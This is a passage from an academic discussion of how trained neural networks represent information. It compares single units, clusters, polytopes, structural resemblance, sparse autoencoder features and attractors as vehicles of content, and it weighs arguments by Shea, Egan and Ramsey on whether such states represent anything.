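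Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplifying the models' attention heads changed more of their correct predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. For words repeated from earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so an explanation that fails on one kind of unfamiliar input can still be accurate on another.

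### Predicting which answers are right

If an explanation identifies what a network relies on when it succeeds, it should help us predict when the network will succeed again. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. One task was to determine whether an item's price was between two amounts.

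Their most successful method uses variables found by distributed alignment search on familiar prompts. To assess the model's answer to a new prompt without knowing the right answer, a researcher copies a variable's value from the run on that prompt into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the new answer came from this variable, the other runs should give the answers that the proposed algorithm predicts. The more reliably they do, the more likely the method rates the new answer to be right.

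In one test, Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar signs in the price task with lira signs, which reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table shows how well three methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
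|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first few tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe at the end of the prompt, trained to recognise right answers | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the causal variable into familiar runs | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. The causal method was much more stable and did best in eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. This links the mechanism and generalisation criteria, because a property the network uses can still predict its behaviour well on unfamiliar inputs when a property that merely correlates with success does not.

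The method depends on inputs sharing a common mechanism. Questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, share little except their multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the method scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 scored by the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that had strong effects under intervention but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. A variable can therefore be part of the mechanism without explaining which answers are correct.

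### What a model of orbits learned

A network's success can also lead us to attribute too much to it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems. A natural explanation would be that it represented the force of gravity, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ a distance $r$ apart.

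To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$. They recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

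They found something similar with the board game Othello. Their models usually predicted legal moves. When a model was trained further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. This fits Shea's rule for assigning content, which considers only properties relevant to a network's outputs.

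The evidence is indirect, because the test measures how a model learns a new task rather than what its hidden activity contained beforehand. The test also requires more than the generalisation criterion does. The orbit model succeeded on new orbits, and Shea's criterion requires an account to explain that success. The experiment gives us reason to doubt one explanation of it but does not show which explanation is right.

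In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the input codes. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the codes for neighbouring bins were unrelated at the start of training. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many positions the model could use. They then used linear probes to look for the forces in Newton's account of orbits and the measurements of an ellipse in Kepler's earlier geometrical account. The table shows the share of the variation in each that the best probes could recover.

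| Positions available to the model | Forces | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Models trained on the same task can evidently make different quantities easy to read from their activity. The models with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so the more Newtonian model was not the better predictor. But probes cannot show that a model uses the quantities they detect. In these simulations the sun never changes, so the planet's position alone determines the force, and the probes mainly measured how directly available the force was in the models' activity.

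Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would cope with radically unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. Knocking a planet onto a new orbit partway through would be one way to test it. A model that uses only the last two positions should recover almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 should make errors until none of those positions are from the old orbit.

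### Explaining generalisation by training

A rival view is that we can explain generalisation by the network's architecture, its data and the biases of its training procedure, without looking inside the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording's advice to concentrate on how networks learn fits this view.

The unit with two weights shows how such a bias works. Suppose both weights start at 0. The training example (1, 1) affects them equally, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at each step and ends with weights of 1 and 1 rather than 2 and 0. Of all the weights that fit the example, these have the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent tends to find small weights in linear models, even when the training objective doesn't penalize large ones. If small weights suit the task, the model will do well on new inputs.

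Biases of this kind matter in some cases. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition did not generalise without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. With enough training data, the delay in generalising disappeared. But weight decay raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new pictures only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The bias of a training procedure also cannot be the whole explanation, because the same procedure led to chance performance when the labels were random. The explanation must also include how the bias suits the regularities in the data.

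An explanation that covers both a network's training process and its training data may be the best account of why the network came to generalise, but it does not explain how the network handles a new input. After training, the network's response to an input depends on its current weights, so two networks with identical weights would process the input in the same way even if they had been trained differently.

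The starting weights, data and training procedure determine the final weights and therefore every new answer, as a defender of the rival view could point out. But this fact, like the complete weight matrix, does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues could often tell them apart on unfamiliar prompts because they had identified something the model relied on when it was right.

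The two explanations cover different facts, even for the unit with two weights. Its training explains why both weights are 1. The unit outputs 2 for the new input (2, 0) because those weights make it add its inputs, and that output is correct only if the task is addition.

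## How rival accounts of network representation score

Before Shea proposed clusters as vehicles, researchers usually assigned contents to a hidden layer one unit at a time. Other theorists have looked for vehicles in regions, distances, directions and movements in activation space. Several of them mainly wanted a theory of content, but each proposal also implies something about what the vehicles are, so we can judge it by the four criteria.

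### Single units

The case for single units starts from the output layer, where whoever trains the network decides what each unit stands for. A researcher who treats hidden units the same way looks at the inputs that activate a unit most and identifies its microfeature as what they have in common. A pattern of activation across the layer then represents a mixture of these microfeatures, each weighted by its unit's activation.

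This view is appealing because every hidden unit in the XOR networks has a clear content and helps to produce the answer. In network A, one unit is active when at least one input is on, and the other only when both are. In network B, one unit is active when only the first input is on, and the other when only the second is. The view's main weakness is that no unit in A has the same content as a unit in B, even though both networks compute XOR.

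This kind of mismatch is one of Shea's objections. Another is that microfeatures are often lists of unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues describe a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Shea also objects that, because each pattern is a mixture of all the microfeatures, adding a unit would change what every pattern in the layer represents, even if the network kept giving the same answers. Researchers have also sometimes found two units that respond almost identically to the same samples, and Shea thinks it makes more sense to count them as one vehicle.

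The best evidence for meaningful single units comes from image classifiers. Williams and colleagues cite 2014 work by Zeiler and Fergus that suggested single units may encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Olah and colleagues later found that four classifiers with different designs all have units that respond to curves at a particular angle. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues used one network's weights to work out how it detects curves, then wrote weights by hand that did a similar job.

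Curve detectors do well on the first three criteria. The weights show how they work, the description "responds to curves at this angle" mentions no particular weight, and several networks have them. They also respond to curves in new images, but they can explain only a small part of a classifier's success on those images, because networks that memorise random labels seem to have similar detectors. Shea's objections therefore count against treating every hidden unit as a vehicle, but some units may well be vehicles.

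### Regions that lead to the same answer

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes that the vehicles are *polytopes*, which are regions with flat sides. Townsend explains how to find them. If an output unit gives one answer when $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$ is positive and another when it is negative, the unit divides the hidden layer's activation space in two along a straight line. Several output units divide the space along several lines, and each region between the lines is a vehicle.

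Azhar assigns contents to the regions using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. An input class $x$ and a region $y$ contribute

$$p(x, y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

to the total, where $p(x, y)$ is the proportion of inputs that belong to the class and also fall in the region. The contribution is positive if the class and the region go together more often than we would expect by chance. The region represents the class with the largest contribution.

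Suppose the output unit produces "warm" whenever $h_1$ is above 0.5. Of the seven coloured cards, the two red and two orange ones then fall in the warm region, and so does Blue 3, which the network misclassifies. The other two blue cards fall in the cool region.

| Region | Contribution of warm cards | Contribution of cool cards |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | $\frac{4}{7}\log_2\frac{7}{5} = 0.28$ | $\frac{1}{7}\log_2\frac{7}{15} = -0.16$ |
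| Cool | 0 | $\frac{2}{7}\log_2\frac{7}{3} = 0.35$ |

The warm region therefore represents its input as a warm card, and the network misrepresents Blue 3. Shea has to leave out misclassified samples when looking for clusters, but this method can include them.

The example also raises the disjunction problem. Why does the region represent "warm" and not "warm or Blue 3", which is true of every card in it? Azhar's solution depends on the details of the paper's causal and informational account of content. The formula alone does not solve the problem, because the class "warm or Blue 3" would contribute $\frac{5}{7}\log_2\frac{7}{5} = 0.35$, more than the 0.28 for "warm". Someone must rule out such classes beforehand, much as Shea does by allowing only natural properties.

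Polytopes are better than clusters in one respect, because rescaling a hidden unit moves the boundaries along with the points and so cannot change which points belong together. Polytopes also put network B's points (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the same region, which grouping by distance does not do.

Azhar's polytopes do worse on mechanism and generalisation. Knowing that a card's activity is in the warm region tells us no more than the answer "warm" does. The region leaves out the separate clusters for red and orange cards, so it doesn't explain how the network reached its answer. Networks that give the same answers automatically have matching regions, and every new card that gets the right answer automatically falls in the right region. The boundaries do show which changes in hidden activity would change the answer, but the polytopes explain the network's success only a little better than a description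 of its inputs and outputs does.

Some researchers use "polytope" for a finer division, based on which of a network's ReLU units are active. In network B, (1, 0) activates one hidden unit, (0, 1) activates the other, and the remaining inputs activate neither, so this division adds information beyond the network's answers. But 80 units have $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, possible combinations of active and inactive units. *On polytopes*, a critique of this approach, argues that nobody could list all the regions of a realistic network, and that even an algorithm advertised as fast takes time proportional to the number of regions.

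### Arrangements that mirror the task

The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie think that activation patterns get their contents from how they are arranged relative to one another. They compare a hidden layer to a map. The lines on a weather map are close together where air pressure changes steeply, so distances on paper correspond to differences in pressure, although paper and air have little else in common. O'Brien and Opie call this *second-order resemblance*. One system resembles another in this way if we can pair at least some of its objects and relations with those of the other, so that whenever a relation holds among objects in the first, its partner holds among the corresponding objects in the second.

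On this view, each pattern of activity is a vehicle, and what it represents depends on how the whole arrangement of patterns mirrors the task. Paul Churchland held a similar view, in which each category has a typical point in activation space and a pattern's distance from that point reflects how unusual the input is as an example of the category. Both views allow two points in the same cluster to have slightly different contents, which the radical version of Shea's proposal does not.

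Townsend tested the idea on 660 networks that classified coloured chips from measurements of the light they reflect. Each network classified the chips by hue, lightness or saturation (how intense the colour is). About half used the 627 chips from Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, and the rest used a larger set. Townsend compared distances between activation points as Laakso and Cottrell had done, then compared the average points for each category with the structure of the task. For hue, this structure was equally spaced points around a circle, and for lightness and saturation it was a scale of numbers. The table gives the average correlations for the smaller set of chips.

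| Distances compared | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between all chips, in two networks | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Between category averages, in two networks | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Between chips in the same category, in two networks | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Between category averages, in a network and in the task | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Between all chips, in a network's input and hidden layers | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

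Networks trained on different tasks were much less alike, despite receiving the same inputs. The correlation between hue and lightness networks was only 0.17. The hidden layers had evidently rearranged the chips to suit the task, and had done so in similar ways across networks with a few to 25 hidden units.

With five hues, the correlation of 0.89 with the task shows little more than that neighbouring hues were closer together than others. Five equally spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for the rest. The networks that learned ten hues provide better evidence, with a correlation of 0.97 over 45 distances. Some of the match may also come from the input light, because the category averages in the inputs already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layers. We would need to compare the inputs with the task to know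 how much training added.

Townsend concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters do, because a cluster account leaves out the consistent relations between categories. But a property can be consistent without helping a network succeed. Townsend acknowledges that the networks do not explicitly use these relations and calls them *unexploited content*, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A hue network must keep red apart from yellow and green, but it is not rewarded for placing red closer to yellow than to green. The arrangement meets the mechanism criterion only if it affects the network's answers.

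Townsend's own face networks are a reason to doubt that a shared arrangement of categories makes much difference. The smaller networks all succeeded, but the distances between their representations of different people hardly matched from one network to another, so a shared arrangement cannot explain their success.

Mamak and Miłkowski, who favour structural similarity as a basis for neural representation, admit that how mechanisms use it "remains undertheorized". They suggest that a system could compare information from several structural correspondences at once and detect conflicts between them.

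Structural resemblance can meet the mechanism criterion, but someone has to show that the network uses the resemblance. Some networks clearly do, such as those that use the clock method for modular addition, which works only because positions on its circles mirror relations between numbers.

Resemblance alone also cannot determine what each point represents. Five equally spaced points match the circle of hues in ten ways, because we can rotate or reflect the circle, so the arrangement doesn't determine which point stands for red. We also need the points' connections to actual inputs. Churchland's later theory included these connections, and Shea's rule for assigning contents to clusters uses them too.

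### Directions and sparse features

Most researchers who study the internals of current language models look for vehicles among directions in activation space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model's activity for an input is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly the corresponding feature is present:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

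Here $f(x)$ is the activity for input $x$, the $a_i$ are fixed directions and the $z_i(x)$ are the strengths. For a headline about a Wimbledon final, the strengths for tennis, England and championship matches might be high, while nearly all the others would be 0.

A layer can represent more features than it has units if only a few are present at a time. Suppose a layer of two units represents three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If at most two features are ever present and strengths cannot be negative, the activity $(0.5, 0.87)$ can only come from equal amounts of the first two. Each unit helps represent several features, which would explain why single units often respond to unrelated things.

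To find the directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that is trained to reproduce a model's activity. It first converts the activity into a long list of numbers, most of which must be 0. Each number has its own direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activity by multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results. Researchers then guess what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

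Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this method gives a stable answer. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if both its incoming and outgoing weights pointed in similar directions. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B.

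Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. One, for example, responded to abbreviated place names in legal citations. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but does not list the features a model truly uses.

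These results concern the abstraction criterion more than sharing, because all the autoencoders described the same network. A description of a network's vehicles should not depend on the starting weights of the tool used to find them.

One possible explanation is that some features lie in a small shared space with no preferred directions. A map can describe the same area using north and east as its axes or any other two directions at right angles. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders with different starting weights nearly always recovered the other 80, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders still found similar planes. If language models are like this, the stable vehicle is sometimes a whole plane or larger space, and the directions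 within it are as arbitrary as the numbers in a transformer's queries.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from the model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the model's activity nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the larger run, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million. The 5-million-token autoencoder also did nearly as well on a test of whether removing features linked to one class of inputs affects mainly that class. Two largely different sets of features can therefore support similar interventions, so success in such tests does not show that the network uses a particular set.

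Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly and the inputs are varied enough, there is one most efficient set of features. Any smaller set that describes the same activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single input. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes an extra word for "without a pavement".

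The theory predicts that an autoencoder will find the most common features first and that larger autoencoders will keep them and add others. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with around 4,000 features also appeared in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. When a simpler method, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, was applied to different kinds of text, the results usually had no directions in common and never shared more than 15%.

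The theory also explains a puzzling effect called *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad feature would return in an even larger autoencoder, and they found examples of this.

These findings are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine autoencoders and the rarest in only one. Some common features may be stable across runs while many others vary. But Peng and colleagues studied different models and varied the size and data of the autoencoders, so their results do not show that the instability in Llama would disappear with larger autoencoders.

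There is less evidence about whether separate networks share directions. Ghosh and colleagues cite work finding that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features are similar across language models, even if individual features do not match. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers moved a pattern of activity from Qwen2 into Phi-3. This shifted Phi-3's output towards topics associated with the original input, compared with a control, but the text Phi-3 went on to write had a different subject from the source's. The pattern affected both models, but it did not clearly have the same content in both, and the result comes from only one pair of models.

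Some features do not fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They showed by intervention that models use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. A single direction could not do this. Sunday and Tuesday, for instance, have the same position along the line from the centre of the circle through Monday.

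Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a similar case. As a car's position in an image varies, the model's activity traces a curved string of points, and nearby points on the string correspond to nearby positions of the car. To test whether the string carries the representation of the car's position, a researcher can fit a curve to it, move the activity along the curve and check whether the car moves in the model's predicted image.

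An autoencoder has to approximate a curve with many straight directions, and it can do so in more than one way. Paulo and Belrose suggest this could explain some of the disagreement between their autoencoders. Curved features also give structural resemblance a way to meet the mechanism criterion, because a model that counts forward through the week uses the order of the points on the curve.

### Attractors and paths

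All of these accounts concern a network's activity at a single moment. In a *recurrent* network, such as Elman's, activity feeds back into the hidden layer, so its next state depends on its present state as well as on the next input:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

One candidate for a vehicle in such a network is an *attractor*, a state or set of states towards which nearby states move. Take a single unit that follows the rule $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ after its input has ended. If it starts at 0.2, its next values are 0.38, 0.64, 0.86 and 0.94, and it settles near 0.96. If it starts at any negative value, it settles near −0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of its input. John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory uses the same principle, and a network given part of a stored pattern settles into the whole pattern.

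Shea mentions attractors as close relatives of clusters, but their boundaries are less arbitrary. An attractor has a *basin*, the set of states that lead to it, and the network's dynamics determine where the basin ends. In the example, the boundary is at 0. The starting values 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but belong to different basins, so grouping states by distance would wrongly put them together.

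Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a more complex example in *Reverse Engineering Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification Reveals Line Attractor Dynamics* (2019). They trained recurrent networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The hidden activity stayed near a line of almost stable states. Positive words pushed it one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and between these words it stayed roughly where it was. A network's position on the line was therefore a running total of the evidence. This explains how the network can classify reviews it wasn't trained on, since new reviews use many of the same words and the network adds up their effects in the same way.

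Attractors also do well on the sharing criterion. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of networks of several designs on three simple tasks. Measures of similarity between their activation patterns depended strongly on the design. But the networks often had the same layout of stable states and the same transitions between them, which a comparison of distances would have missed.

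These networks were small and their tasks were simple. A network that reads a sentence may receive the next word before its activity settles into an attractor. In such cases the vehicle of representation may be a *trajectory*, the path that activity follows over time. Elman plotted the hidden activity of a network reading longer sentences and found that, before the verb, it followed different paths for singular and plural subjects. The network needed this difference to predict the verb's form.

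To meet the abstraction criterion, an account of trajectories needs a rule for when two paths count as the same. Two sentences rarely produce the same series of states, so without such a rule almost every sentence would have its own vehicle. One possible rule counts paths as the same if they pass through the same basins in the same order. To test the mechanism criterion, a researcher could move the activity from one path to another partway through a sentence and check whether the later states and outputs change as predicted. The generalisation criterion requires new sentences to follow a familiar path because they share a relevant property with earlier ones, such as a plural subject.

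Geiger and colleagues argue that some vehicles are operations. Their example is a one-step circuit with an idle variable, in which they say no set of points could represent that two shapes are the same. They instead identify the vehicle with the intervention that would make the circuit represent this. That may suit a general theory of computation, but it does not meet Shea's mechanism criterion. A process can meet that criterion only if the network itself carries it out when performing its task, and here a researcher carries out the intervention.

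### The accounts compared

None of these accounts meets all four criteria for every network, and different accounts may suit different networks or different layers of the same network. Each account's score in the table is based on the best evidence for it. The table also includes clusters for comparison.

| Account | Mechanism | Abstraction | Sharing | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | Met by some units, such as curve detectors | Met in ordinary hidden layers, but not where coordinates are arbitrary | Met by some early image features, but rarely elsewhere | Weak: the clearest examples explain little of the success |
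| Clusters | Met if swapping patterns within a cluster preserves the effects that matter | Met if distances do not depend on an arbitrary scale | Met by networks that group inputs in the same way | Met if new inputs fall in a cluster because of a relevant property, and the clusters do not just repeat the answers |
| Azhar's polytopes | Partly met: the weights fix the boundaries, but the regions repeat the answers | Met | Met by all networks that give the same answers | Not met: restates the success |
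| Structural resemblance | Met only if the network uses the relations, as in the clock method | Met if distances do not depend on an arbitrary scale | Strong in the colour networks, weak in the small face networks | Not shown for the colour networks |
| Directions and sparse features | Met only if interventions show that the network uses them | Partly met: many features depend on the autoencoder | Some evidence for shared spaces, less for shared directions | Little direct evidence |
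| Attractors | Met in small networks whose dynamics researchers have worked out | Met | Strong for simple tasks | Met if new inputs lead to the same attractors because of a relevant property |

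## Whether meeting the criteria shows that a network represents anything

An account can meet all four criteria without showing that its vehicles have contents. For example, someone could agree that vowels produce a certain kind of hidden state in NETtalk, and that this state helps it pronounce new words, but deny that the state represents anything.

The answer partly depends on what "represent" means. Researchers often call a state a representation simply because a system uses it to do a task. In that sense, any account that meets the mechanism criterion is about representations. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, that the state is about something and can be wrong about it. Shea thinks success on new inputs shows that networks have representations in this stronger sense.

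### The argument from success to content

The argument in Shea's thesis goes roughly as follows:

1. A trained network performs the same internal operations on new samples as on training samples and keeps getting the right answers, which is very unlikely to be luck.
2. The input codes cannot explain this, because the new codes differ from the old ones. The new samples must therefore share some task-relevant property with the training samples.
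3. The network keeps track of this property by means of its clusters, so the clusters represent it.

Shea acknowledges that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Its second step is too strong, because similarity between input codes can sometimes explain a right answer. Experiments like Elman's, in which every input code differs equally from every other, can rule out this explanation.

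The last step is the weakest, because it goes from keeping track of a property to representing it. For example, someone might choose the mesh of a sieve for separating sand from gravel by trying it on a few buckets. The sieve then works on new buckets because the new grains of sand share a relevant property with the old ones, their small size. The first two steps are true of the sieve with small changes of wording. Yet we learn nothing more about how it works by adding that a grain's falling through represents the grain as small.

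Shea also argues that clusters have real contents because they can misrepresent. But a thin piece of gravel can slip through the sieve, and we could call that misrepresentation too if we had already decided that falling through means "small". A theory of content has to allow for error, but the possibility of error is not independent evidence that there is any content.

### Explaining a network without content

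The eliminativist argument is that networks lack the separate states that everyday psychology requires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, discussed a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to judge whether each of 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", was true. Everyday psychology assumes that a person can act on one belief while another plays no part. But each weight in this network helps to store many sentences, so no separate part stores "Dogs have fur" and could cause a particular answer on its own. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus one more, had different weights throughout. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that networks can store the same sentence without sharing any feature that connectionist theory could describe.

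An account that met the sharing criterion would be evidence against that conclusion. Part of the argument also does not apply to Shea's clusters, because they are patterns of activity produced by the current input, not information stored in the weights. A network could have a distinct state for "this card is red" even if no weight is reserved for red cards. Networks could therefore have separate states with content, though this does not show that they have separate stored beliefs.

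Shea adds that the contents found in hidden layers have been fairly ordinary, such as vowels and consonants. Critics could reply that researchers found ordinary categories because they looked for those. Shea accepts that the way to find out is to apply the theory to many more networks.

A different objection is that contents explain nothing about what a network does, even if the network has distinct states. William Ramsey raised it in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997). Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) reports that Ramsey distinguished two ways contents might be useful. They might simply help researchers think about a system, or they might help to explain causally what it does. According to Tonneau's book review *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey later argued that only the structured representations of the classical computational theory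 deserve the name, and that many other so-called representations are more like receptors, which respond to a condition and pass on its effects.

In one of Ramsey's examples, pulling a rifle's trigger releases the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement reliably indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and it has an appropriate effect, but we do not need to say that it represents a finger. A sceptic can likewise accept the rest of the explanation of NETtalk's vowel state without saying that the state represents anything. Vowel letters cause the state, the state helps cause vowel sounds, and facts about English explain why those sounds are correct.

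A network's impressive behaviour does not show that it represents anything. Shea cites the philosopher Daniel Haybron (2000) for the point that even if a network computes a certain function, that is not enough to show that its hidden layer has contents.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan has developed the most careful version of this view. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, accepts that vehicles are real and have real effects, but regards their contents as an "intentional gloss", a convenient way of describing them. The theory itself has three parts:

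- the mathematical function that the system computes;
- the algorithm and internal structures that compute it;
- facts about the environment, including what the internal states correlate with under normal conditions.

Egan thinks these are enough to explain why a system succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Egan's *How to think about mental content* distinguishes the *mathematical content* in such a theory from *cognitive content*, which concerns things like edges or flies.

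The mathematics explains nearly everything about the modular addition networks, because their task is arithmetic. To explain NETtalk, we also need to know that a certain state occurs with vowels in English text and that vowels need different sounds from consonants. For Egan, "this state represents vowels" is shorthand for facts like these.

A gloss can still help researchers keep track of what is happening in a system, and it can stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet. For example, someone studying vision might call an unknown structure an "edge" representation before finding out how it works. Labels for features in language models often seem to serve a similar purpose.

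Egan's main argument is that the facts do not determine a single content for an internal state. When a frog snaps at a fly, one of its internal states responds to something that is at once a fly, food and a small dark moving thing. Philosophers have proposed each of these as the state's content. Egan thinks the best choice depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" might suit an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" might suit an account of its visual system.

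NETtalk raises the same problem. The letters that produce its vowel state are vowels, but they are also letters whose correct output includes a value for vowel height. Both properties are relevant to the task, and Shea's content rule doesn't clearly determine which one the state represents.

Egan could accept that clusters meet all four criteria and still regard "red" as a gloss on the cluster that red cards produce.

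### What content might add

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, accepts that we could describe all of a system's internal causes and effects without mentioning content. Such a description, like a wiring diagram, would be the same wherever the system was. Content relates this description to the system's surroundings and shows how its internal steps solve a problem there. Once a system is in an environment, its parts correlate with particular things outside it, and Shea argues that contents built from these relations are as real as the relations.

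The 2018 book sets stricter conditions. A system must have a *task function*, an outcome that it brings about across a range of inputs and circumstances. The outcome must also have a suitable history, such as natural selection, learning or deliberate design. The system's internal states then have content if it achieves the outcome by running an algorithm on them that uses their relations to the world.

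For example, Shea describes a monkey that learns to choose whichever of two collections has more objects. Many different visual patterns can produce the same activity in its number-sensitive neurons, and it may need a different arm movement each time to reach the right collection. If we described only its retinal patterns and muscle movements, we would have a long list of unrelated cases. Saying that the monkey represents how many objects there are identifies what the cases have in common. Shea calls this *bridging*.

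The rifle has no bridging, because one kind of pull produces one kind of movement. Describing what the firing pin represents would only repeat the causal explanation in other words. The same is true of the sieve. The 2018 account can therefore exclude both, although the sieve seems to fit the 2003 argument.

Bridging is a matter of degree. Shea allows that a thermostat with two ways of sensing temperature may have contents, but says they add little or nothing to an explanation of what it does. NETtalk is probably closer to the thermostat than to the monkey. Each letter has its own input unit, so a short list of letters could largely replace the word "vowel" in an explanation, although "y" would need extra rules. The case for representation is stronger with an image classifier, because no short list of pixel patterns covers all the ways a cat can look.

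Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that we can describe these broader patterns without content. We can say that the monkey's neurons correlate with the number of objects, and that this correlation explains its success. Shea had anticipated this objection and argued that anyone who accepts these facts is disputing only the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because the explanation works without content.

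Shea and Egan have one substantive disagreement, about whether one of several correlated properties is the real content. Shea chooses the correlation that most directly explains success. A frog, for example, feeds itself because its internal state correlates with nutritious flying objects. If we cite small black things instead, we also have to explain that they are usually nutritious. Egan objects that the frog relies on both correlations equally, and that the preference for a shorter explanation is ours.

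Egan seems to have the stronger argument about the generalisation criterion. If two task-relevant properties could vary separately in new inputs, we can test which one affects the network's state. If they always vary together, choosing one as the content won't change what we predict.

### Whether success is the right thing to explain

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book, Rupert (2021) objects that cognitive science mainly explains behaviour that departs from what we would otherwise expect, rather than success. For instance, people who see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name furniture. An explanation would probably mention representations, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Rupert makes a similar point about delusions, doodles and throwing a broken can-opener across the room.

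Rupert also thinks that Shea gives cognitive science too much of a normative role, one concerned with what is good or bad. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* answers part of this worry by arguing that a honeybee's dance can be correct or incorrect about where nectar is without implying that the bee ought to do anything. But this does not answer the complaint that success is the wrong target.

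Rupert's objection has less force for trained networks than for people, because training gives a network a definite task and we often want to explain its success at that task. Still, the generalisation criterion is too narrow, because it mentions only correct performance. In the bracket-matching transformer, the internal directions that helped it find the right bracket also helped to explain which wrong ones it chose. An account is better if it explains a network's errors as well as its successes.

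### Other lists of conditions

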